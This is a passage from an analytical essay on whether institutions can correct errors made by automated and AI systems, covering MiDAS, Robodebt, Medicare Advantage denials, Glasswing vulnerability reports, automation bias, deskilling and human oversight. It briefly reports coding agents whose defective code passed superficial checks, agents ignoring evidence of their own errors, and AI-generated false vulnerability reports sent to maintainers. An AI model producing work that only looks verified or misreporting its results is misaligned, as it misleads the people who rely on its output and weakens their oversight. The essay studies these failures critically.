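The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in its 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen online contact had 10 days to answer, and the rest had 14. If no answer came, the system recorded that the person had deliberately misled the agency, though it had no means of judging intent. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the person also stated that they had not given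 false information on purpose.

MiDAS then billed claimants for the overpaid money and a penalty of two to four times that amount. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days could lose their tax refunds and part of their wages. For one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, the agency calculated an overpayment of $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380.

After Michigan's unemployment agency switched off the automatic decisions, it reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for each type of decision, and the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total.

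| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

An earlier review of 22,427 cases reversed 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), and that figure became the best known. None of these percentages is an error rate for all benefit claims, because they cover only people the agency had accused. Most people whose findings the agency reversed had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud.

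Investigators seem to have prevented some wrong accusations, though they may also have received different cases. They still got 44% wrong, probably in part because staff could decide cases with the same "logic trees", or chains of fixed rules, that the computer used. Staff who did so would often have reached the same answer as the computer.

By the agency's count, people appealed 4,955 of the fraud findings, or about 7%. Even if all the appealed findings were wrong, they were only about 10% of the wrong findings. If everyone accused had appealed, the appeals system would have faced almost 14 times as many fraud cases.

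Michigan's appeals process was already struggling. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of unemployment appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. MiDAS may not have caused all of that backlog, because the auditor's graph starts four months before the system opened and includes cases other than fraud. Michigan also had a large number of errors that nobody contested, so the length of the queue gave little idea of how much was going wrong.

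The agency had other warnings. According to a 2021 ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and manager at the agency, had recommended against the rules for finding fraud, but he said his advice "went unheeded". The director ordered the shutdown around August 2015 because staff reported that the system was finding fraud too often. The U.S. Department of Labor then told the agency that federal rules required a full investigation before any fraud finding and prohibited automated systems from making such findings.

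### Income averaging in Australia

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, tried to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found in 2023 that the scheme had relied heavily on averaging people's income over time, which was neither accurate nor lawful.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $13,000 over 13 fortnights of work and claims benefits in the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads the $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year and is especially unsuitable for students,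 because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

Michigan made a similar mistake by averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. The state Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to this averaging, about halfway through the later part of the agency's review.

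The Australian inquiry into Robodebt called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023), but kept one chapter of its report sealed. After the chapter's release, the World Socialist Web Site (2026) reported that the inquiry had referred five public servants and the former prime minister Scott Morrison for possible investigation or legal action. A referral does not establish wrongdoing, but the delay shows how long people can wait to learn who might have to answer for such a scheme.

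Robodebt and MiDAS both applied simple rules that officials had approved. Neither was AI in today's sense, and the American judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". We therefore can't infer from them how often a language model would misjudge the same files. A modern system might well detect that a student had worked for only half the year. But any system that lets an agency accuse people faster than they can respond may cause the same kind of harm, particularly if the agency treats silence as guilt.

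Officials could have used the same software differently. One of Michigan's contractors had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. But the contractor also wanted staff to become less reluctant to find fraud, so the examiner's review might not have been a strong safeguard.

### When people have to prove their innocence

An agency that wants money back normally has to collect evidence first. Michigan instead counted an unanswered letter as fraud, though it proves nothing. This affects two parts of the capacity condition, because people who are wrongly found to have committed fraud after missing a letter are also less likely to appeal.

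Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 honest people and 300 of the letters go to old addresses or unread inboxes. The agency finds that all 300 people committed fraud. A second letter explaining their right to appeal goes to the same addresses and inboxes. The error rate, e, has risen, the share of errors that people contest, a, has fallen, and the appeals office sees little sign of trouble.

Kristen Mendyk, another Michigan claimant, had moved before the agency sent its accusations to her old address. Between 2014 and 2016 the state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. When the agency reconsidered her case, its letter came back as undeliverable too. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes a state audit that found inadequate notice had stopped people from appealing in time. When people did appeal, the agency's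 fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases.

Even people who receive the letter may lack the evidence. Robodebt recipients often had to find bank statements and payslips going back several years, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, though the department had the power to demand those records itself. An agency could ask a large employer for all its workers' records at once, but under Robodebt each worker had to ask separately, sometimes for records from a job they had left years earlier.

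In its review, Michigan put the burden of proof back on the accuser. If the original finding had relied on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. The agency therefore reversed many findings without any new evidence, because missing evidence now counted against the accuser instead of the accused.

It is still reasonable to expect some effort from claimants. Mendyk accepted that she had a duty to keep her address up to date and that she had reported the wrong wages, though she said the error was a mistake. She later signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud. Cahoo had deleted some emails from the agency and left its online letters unread because she was no longer claiming benefits.

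In 2023, a federal appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity from claims by Cahoo, Mendyk and two others. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* notes that the four had received notices months or years before the state took any money, and could have appealed through several levels in that time. The court held only that the notices broke no clearly established law, and did not decide whether they were constitutional. An appeal process can therefore protect officials from a lawsuit even if it corrects very few errors.

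### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the American government's health insurance for older and disabled people. They often require the insurer's approval before a patient receives expensive care, and some insurers use AI to review the requests. A denial can leave a patient without care that a doctor ordered.

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided about 52.8 million prior authorisation requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed.

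These percentages imply about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. More than 3.6 million denials were not appealed. As with platform appeals, these were probably wrong less often than the appealed ones. But if even 20% were wrong, that would be about 726,000 errors, nearly twice as many as the appeals corrected.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer judged badly. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document, which the doctor then supplied. The patient still had to wait for care, and a successful appeal can't recover weeks of missed rehabilitation.

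The differences between companies also make a low appeal rate hard to interpret. Patients or their doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed decisions, while the insurer Centene reversed 95.5%. Few appeals may mean that an insurer's decisions are sound, that the paperwork deters patients, or that doctors have found another treatment.

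The published data don't separate denials that involved AI from those that people made alone, and they don't show which treatments insurers denied. We therefore can't determine from them whether AI has made denials more or less accurate. Any extra errors would enter a process in which people contest about one denial in nine.

In the United States, a rule in force since 2023 forbids Medicare Advantage insurers from applying stricter coverage criteria than the government's own programme uses, and another gives them less time to decide. In 2026, officials are also testing the collection of data on each type of service, which they expect to require from all plans in 2027. The data would help outsiders find groups of patients with many denials and few appeals.

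In January 2026, the government launched a trial of AI-assisted approval in its own programme. The trial, called WISeR, runs in six states and covers services the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds and some treatments for back pain. Preventing unnecessary treatment is a sensible aim. But in 2022, people appealed only 6.4% of the denials in the government programme. If patients in the trial appeal as rarely, the number of successful appeals would be a poor measure of the trial's errors.

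### Thousands of real software flaws

An institution can fall behind even when most of the findings it receives are correct. Programmers have always left security flaws in software, and many have gone unnoticed for years. AI can now find them much faster than people can check and repair them.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Claude models. Part of the project covers open-source software, which small teams, many of them volunteers, often maintain. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the models had found 37,966 possible flaws in this software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94.2% of those were real.

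On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 repairs, as Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. After 164 days, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of repairs for 629. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day over that period, and Anthropic learned of about 3 repairs a day. The number of reported flaws without a known repair grew from 1,499 to 4,458.

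Anthropic also keeps a public ledger that records the status of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Garrity found only 15 additional fixes in the ledger between early September and early November, and accused the project of "overwhelming" maintainers.

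The ledger understates progress, since Anthropic counts almost three times as many repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures, and that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software. Repairs also take time, so a recently reported flaw that hasn't been repaired is not necessarily a failure. But the backlog tripled by Anthropic's own count, which is hard to attribute to VulnCheck's method.

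Some of the reports were also wrong. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers have to investigate even a false report before they can reject it.

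Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own checking is "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The new service removes that bottleneck by sending reports to maintainers without human review, so the maintainers have to check them. Projects have to opt in, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For its other reports, Anthropic promises in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy to contact a project before sending large volumes and to try to agree on a pace the project can sustain.

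A slower pace protects maintainers from overload but leaves known flaws unfixed for longer, and other people may find them in the meantime. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in about two months, which Garrity thinks is because others had found the same flaws first. Some of them could be attackers, though VulnCheck had seen attackers exploit only 2 of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic.

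In the capacity condition, better detection raises *a*, the share of existing errors that somebody brings to a reviewer. This is usually an improvement. A software maintainer, for example, is better off knowing about a serious flaw. But an institution that has relied on most of its errors staying hidden may have far too few people to correct them once they are found.

### Cancelling every decision at once

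If an institution discovers that a system has made thousands of bad decisions, it could cancel them all, which is much quicker than reviewing each one. Michigan's agency completed its review in August 2017, two years after it switched off the automatic fraud findings. An office that settled 15 cases a day would need more than 11 years to settle 62,784.

Cancelling every decision also cancels the correct ones. In Michigan, that would have removed 43,928 findings that the review reversed and 18,856 that it upheld. Under the threshold rule, cancelling all the computer's own findings, 85% of which were wrong, was the better choice unless dropping a justified finding was more than 5.7 times as bad as leaving a false one in place (0.85 / 0.15). For findings that involved an investigator, that threshold was only about 0.8. The agency could reasonably have cancelled the first group at once and reviewed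 the second.

The agency didn't know these percentages in 2015, but it could have estimated them by checking a random sample of the computer's findings. The share of errors in a sample of 400 would probably have been within four percentage points of the true figure, and checking 400 files takes far less time than checking 40,000.

Cancelling a decision still leaves work to do. Most of the people cleared of fraud had still received too much money, so the agency could drop their penalties in bulk but had to work out what each person owed. It also had to pay more than $20.8 million in refunds. In the first review, 2,571 people were due about $2,100 each.

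Stopping collection is much easier than returning money already collected. Under a court settlement, Michigan suspended all collection based on the automated findings while it reviewed them. The suspension kept the harm from growing and gave the agency time to look at the files. It came too late for some people, including Cahoo, whose bankruptcy was complete before the agency reconsidered her case.

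Refunds don't compensate people for a bankruptcy or months without wages. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a case about MiDAS, that people can usually sue the state for money when an official violates their rights under the state constitution (ACLU of Michigan, *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*). The ruling came almost seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

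Cancelling decisions is harder when the system has wrongly refused something. An agency can simply drop a false accusation, but a patient whose insurer wrongly denied surgery still needs an approval. If a regulator cancelled all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials from 2024, insurers would have to either pay for everything, including treatment that patients didn't need, or decide every request again. New requests would keep arriving at about 145,000 a day.

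The process that takes over when a system stops may not have enough capacity either. Michigan's agency gave fraud decisions back to trained staff in 2015. In December 2022, after the pandemic surge in claims, it had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not paid claims related to nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. People who had done nothing wrong could be waiting for their money because the agency had not yet decided their cases.

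### Using AI to speed up the reviews

AI can also help reviewers by gathering the documents for an appeal, comparing them with the rules and drafting a decision. This raises μ, and it could matter a great deal in offices where staff spend most of their day looking for papers.

In the earlier example, 400 contested cases a day reach a team that can settle 15. If AI helped the team work three times as fast, it could settle 45, and the backlog would still grow by 355 a day. Review would have to speed up by a similar amount to fully make up for a hundredfold increase in decisions.

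In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes faster case-by-case review, but he also wants agencies to audit their AI systems and courts to defer to agencies that do this well. One evaluation of a system can often cover many decisions, so the work of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. He also expects AI to help courts and the public examine records now too large for them to read.

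This reply is strong when many errors share a cause. Suppose an audit finds that one fault causes 90% of the errors in the example. Fixing it cuts new cases from 400 a day to 40, which the faster team can handle. If the office can also settle 90% of the old backlog in bulk, 1,155 of the 11,550 cases remain. With room for five extra cases a day, the team would clear them in 231 days.

An audit is less useful when each error has a different cause, or when the auditors use the same faulty assumption as the system. Michigan's agency could have tested whether MiDAS applied its rules correctly and found little wrong, because the rules treated silence as fraud. Automated appeals carry a related risk. As the complaints about Meta's account bans suggest, a fast review may still be unable to recognise a mistake.

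Speeding up one step can also move the backlog to the next one. Claude finds software flaws faster than security firms can check them, and the firms confirm them faster than maintainers repair them. Anthropic includes a proposed repair when it has one, but a maintainer still has to check that the change doesn't break programs that rely on the software.

Handling appeals faster doesn't help people who never appeal. AI could help them if agencies used it to search for similar cases after each successful appeal. The same tools that let an agency accuse 40,000 people could help it find the ones it had wrongly accused, but staff would still need time to check the results. Caputo notes that American federal agencies recently reported 3,611 uses of AI while the government was cutting its expert workforce. If those cuts include the people who review decisions, the new tools will have to make up for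 the lost staff before they add any capacity.

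## How AI weakens the checks that catch its errors

An institution that buys an AI system usually plans to rely on the reviewers it already has. But working with the system can make those reviewers worse at finding its mistakes, and the institution may keep fewer reviewers. Either change would reduce its capacity to absorb errors after deployment begins.

Suppose a process makes e errors in every 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch a share d of them. The number that gets through is e × (1 − d). If clerks make 50 errors and reviewers catch 80%, 10 get through. Now suppose an AI system cuts the errors to 20, but reviewers catch only 40% of them because they rarely find anything wrong anymore. Then 12 get through, so the public is slightly worse off even though the system makes less than half as many errors as the clerks. Fewer errors would get through than before only if reviewers caught more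 than half of the system's errors.

### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

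Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the scans on which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop in accuracy is less certain, because those scans were different from the others and may have been harder. A hospital would also probably not keep a product that was wrong on 30% of scans.

A small study from July 2026 avoided the first problem by having ten readers assess the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median detection rate for cancers the tool had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But they correctly cleared more of the healthy scans that the tool had wrongly marked, 39% instead of 21%.

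A reader can examine and reject a wrong mark, but nothing alerts the reader to a missed cancer, because the tool leaves the scan unmarked, as it would a healthy one. The paper suggests that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers without adding so many marks that reading slows down.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar problem among pathology experts who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's answer on whether tumour made up more than 25% of the sample. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Time pressure did not make the experts give in to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

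A randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology found more favourable results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that only 32 of 5,264 readings (0.6%) became less accurate after pathologists saw the AI's answer, and that a larger number improved. For a hospital deciding whether the tool helps patients overall, this result matters more.

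The tool was good for the average patient, but the pathologists were a weak check on its errors. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, and in 93 of them the pathologist's final diagnosis was the same wrong answer. The pathologists therefore rejected at most 27 of the 120 wrong answers, or about 23%. Over-reliance explains only part of this, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Pathologists had originally been right in at most 39 of the 120, and in 12 of those they switched to the AI's wrong answer.

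### Doctors working without the software

Loss of skill would affect different patients, those whom doctors treat when the AI is off or out of service. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of examinations tend to prevent more cancer.

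Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for marking possible growths. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The unaided detection rate of the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

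With the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no improvement on their own earlier work. It looks like an improvement only when compared with the 22.4% they found without the software in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of such software in the same way, if doctors in the comparison group had already got used to it.

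The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could be the cause. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more people from waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from earlier ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare to be sure.

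In a published reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that some of the change could be "skill reallocation". Doctors who get help spotting growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. That can be worthwhile, provided the doctors can still work when the software is absent or misleading. The letter recommends regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In response, three of the original researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

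*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. Neither group's before-and-after change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

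The trial is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Both studies could be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their skill again, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. An outage is more like the Polish case, because staff lose software they relied on the day before.

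### Savings that remove the fallback

The fallback is the process that takes over when an AI system is stopped or cannot decide, and it usually relies on people who used to do the work. Most of the savings from AI come from employing fewer of these people, as with Meta's plan to rely less on outside moderators. A manager who cuts their jobs to save money can't also count on their skills as a safeguard.

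Suppose an office has 50 caseworkers who together decide 5,000 applications a week. The office then uses an AI system for 90% of the decisions and keeps eight caseworkers. If a serious fault forces the office to switch the system off for four weeks, the eight caseworkers can decide 800 applications a week, and 16,800 people are left waiting at the end of the four weeks.

The office doesn't need to keep all 50 caseworkers. If 1,500 of the weekly applications are urgent, 15 caseworkers could handle those during a shutdown while the other applications waited. The office would save 35 salaries instead of 42. In normal weeks, the seven extra caseworkers could review the AI's decisions and decide some applications themselves, which would keep them in practice.

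Improving the AI makes reviewers' jobs harder to justify. A reviewer who costs €300 a day and checks 200 files can find ten errors if the system is wrong 5% of the time, at €30 per error. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the same reviewer finds at most one error, at €300. A manager who judges reviewers by the errors they find will want to cut their jobs just as everyone else comes to depend on the system.

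The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a related problem the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasions when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It warns that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills to oversee it, and that eventually nobody left in the organisation may understand the work well enough to do so.

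This could happen without any layoffs. If 5% of an office's experienced staff leave each year and it trains no replacements, 40% will be gone after ten years. The office saves money immediately by not hiring trainees, but the damage to the fallback appears much later and takes years of training to repair. Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research on automation and do not measure how often employers make this mistake.

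### Work that looks finished

Reviewers of human work often get hints about where to look, such as a crossed-out figure or a muddled paragraph that suggests the writer was unsure. A language model can produce equally polished text whether or not it is right, so reviewers need other signs of error. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

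*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent when nothing looks wrong. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it failed an automated check, and in two it contained a defect that the check missed. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

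In one task, the program had to calculate how much a customer owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The participants left 43 of the 71 hidden defects in place. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had tried to check the code.

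| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected 28 defects in total, two of them without following these steps. The biggest drop came between checking something and checking a relevant risk. Some participants simply asked the agent to check its own code, which looks like verification but adds no independent judgment. In five cases, the participant produced the evidence but misread it.

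Advanced programmers corrected 57% of the hidden defects and beginners only 17%, yet the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. If an office's staff lose skill, they may therefore give no warning of it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent was a better sign of careful review than confidence was.

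The failure rate doesn't measure how many defects slip through in real companies. The researchers planted the defects, the tasks were short, and at least one participant made less effort because little was at stake. The share of defects that participants corrected also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

Feedback seemed to help. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they corrected rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. They made extra checks about as often as before but chose better ones, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

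A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the difference needs a larger test.

Giving the review to other AI agents would not necessarily solve the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model classified the runs, so the percentages are uncertain. The finding suggests adding an independent reviewer, which could have caught many of the errors by reading the unused evidence.

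### Adding a check where there was none

AI can also give an institution a check it never had. Many small clinics have nobody to give a second opinion on a scan. If a doctor working alone misses 20% of cancers and software catches half of those, only 10% are missed. If the doctor then becomes careless and misses 30%, and the software still catches half, 15% are missed, still fewer than the original 20%. The doctor's miss rate would have to double to 40% to cancel the benefit.

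Evidence supports some of this optimism. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers even though many scans had only one reader. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study in which AI improved detection and helped radiologists give more attention to suspicious areas. The same shift of attention could be harmful when the software fails to mark a cancer, which may be why the smaller study reported by AuntMinnie found such a large drop.

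The clinic can protect the doctor's independent judgment by asking for a diagnosis before showing the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it also leaves a record of how often the doctor and the AI disagree. It takes longer than reading a scan the software has already marked. The clinic should still plan for days without the software, when the careless doctor would miss 30% of cancers instead of the original 20%.

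### What human oversight requires

Lawmakers often respond to these risks by requiring human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that such rules can make matters worse.

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that they expect people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Having a human reviewer makes a flawed system seem acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to open its evidence to public review.

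Recent frameworks accept much of this criticism. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature on each decision is not enough. It also divides oversight among several roles. A radiologist might correct one report, a developer might look for a decline in accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order changes to the system.

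*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't exercise independent judgment in practice. According to the paper, reviewers need expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their own organisation. A reviewer can lack any one of these while having the others. An official who has to approve 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Another may have plenty of time but see only the AI's summary, or may have to ask permission to reject its recommendation.

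Reviewers also need to be independent of the people who benefit from an approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the two roles and removing targets that reward volume. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks, because a reviewer who is tired of approving correct work may stop reading it.

If reviewers approve 98% of an AI's recommendations, the AI may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. The institution can test which is true by planting known errors among the files, as long as somebody removes them before they take effect. Reviewers who catch 20 of 50 planted errors have a catch rate of 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. The institution can use that rate for d in the formula e × (1 − d) instead of guessing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse it to judge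 individual employees.

These frameworks answer part of Green's objection by turning "a person reviews every decision" into a claim that someone can check. But they are proposals and do not show that reviewers with enough time and authority will catch most errors. If tests find that such reviewers do not, Green's argument still applies, and the institution needs a different safeguard or should not use the system.

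*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that institutions review their capacity to correct errors before counting faster work as progress. Such a review would look beyond the individual reviewer and assess whether people can trace and contest decisions, whether experts can overrule the system, and whether staff learn from near misses. At the Polish colonoscopy centres, it would report detection rates with and without AI and compare both with the rate before the software arrived.

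## Matching a deployment to the capacity for correcting it

An institution can measure how an AI system errs before relying on it, decide how many errors of each kind it can correct, and expand the system's use no faster than it can correct the errors. For example, an invented benefits office receives 1,000 letters every working day, about 100 of them urgent, such as a tenant's report of an eviction notice. Clerks send the urgent letters to a desk where caseworkers read them the same day, and the rest wait in a routine pile for up to ten working days. The office is considering an AI system to do the sorting.

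### Ruling out unsuitable uses early

Some ideas for AI systems are bad enough to reject before anyone measures anything. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) reviewed 774 examples of AI use, including 261 cases of harm, and drew up seven grids, two of them about handling errors, for teams to fill in before they build a system.

One grid compares how often users expect errors with how well they can tolerate them. People who use AI for creative work expect odd results and may even find them helpful. Clinicians were much less tolerant of the many false alarms from a sepsis prediction model, and the model failed partly because the alarms wore them out. The other grid compares how easily people can detect an error with how much effort it takes to correct. Anyone can ignore a bad film recommendation, but correcting a fraud detection system may mean retraining it.

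Placing a use on a grid takes judgment. Saxena and colleagues, for example, consider ChatGPT's invented legal citations hard to detect because a lawyer has to check the whole document, though any one citation is easy to look up. They tried the grids only on six systems whose results were already known, which doesn't test how well the grids predict failure. The grids are mainly useful for getting a team to discuss these questions early.

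Errors in letter sorting are fairly easy to notice and correct. Caseworkers quickly spot a routine letter on the urgent desk. An urgent letter in the routine pile is harder to notice, but easy to move once somebody finds it.

### Running the AI alongside the clerks

The office first records the clerks' errors and who corrects them. It then runs the AI for 20 working days without letting it affect how any letter is handled. An experienced caseworker rereads every letter on which the clerks and the AI disagree, and a random sample of those on which they agree, because both can be wrong about the same letter.

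Of the 2,000 urgent letters in that period, the clerks miss 160 and the AI misses 120. The office corrects such errors mainly when people call because they have had no answer, and staff then find their letters in time. These calls recover 80% of the typed letters that the clerks miss but only 20% of the handwritten ones, because people who write by hand rarely call. If the same rates apply to the AI's errors, the results are as follows.

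| Over 20 working days | Clerks | AI alone | AI with some letters passed to clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent typed letters missed | 140 | 50 | 40 |
| Urgent handwritten letters missed | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Typed letters read too late | 28 | 10 | 8 |
| Handwritten letters read too late | 16 | 56 | 16 |
| All letters read too late | 44 | 66 | 24 |

The AI makes 25% fewer errors than the clerks but leaves 50% more uncorrected. This is because its errors fall on people who are unlikely to call, which the seven questions about error profiles would help the office discover. The last column shows a better arrangement, which the office can work out from the same records without another trial.

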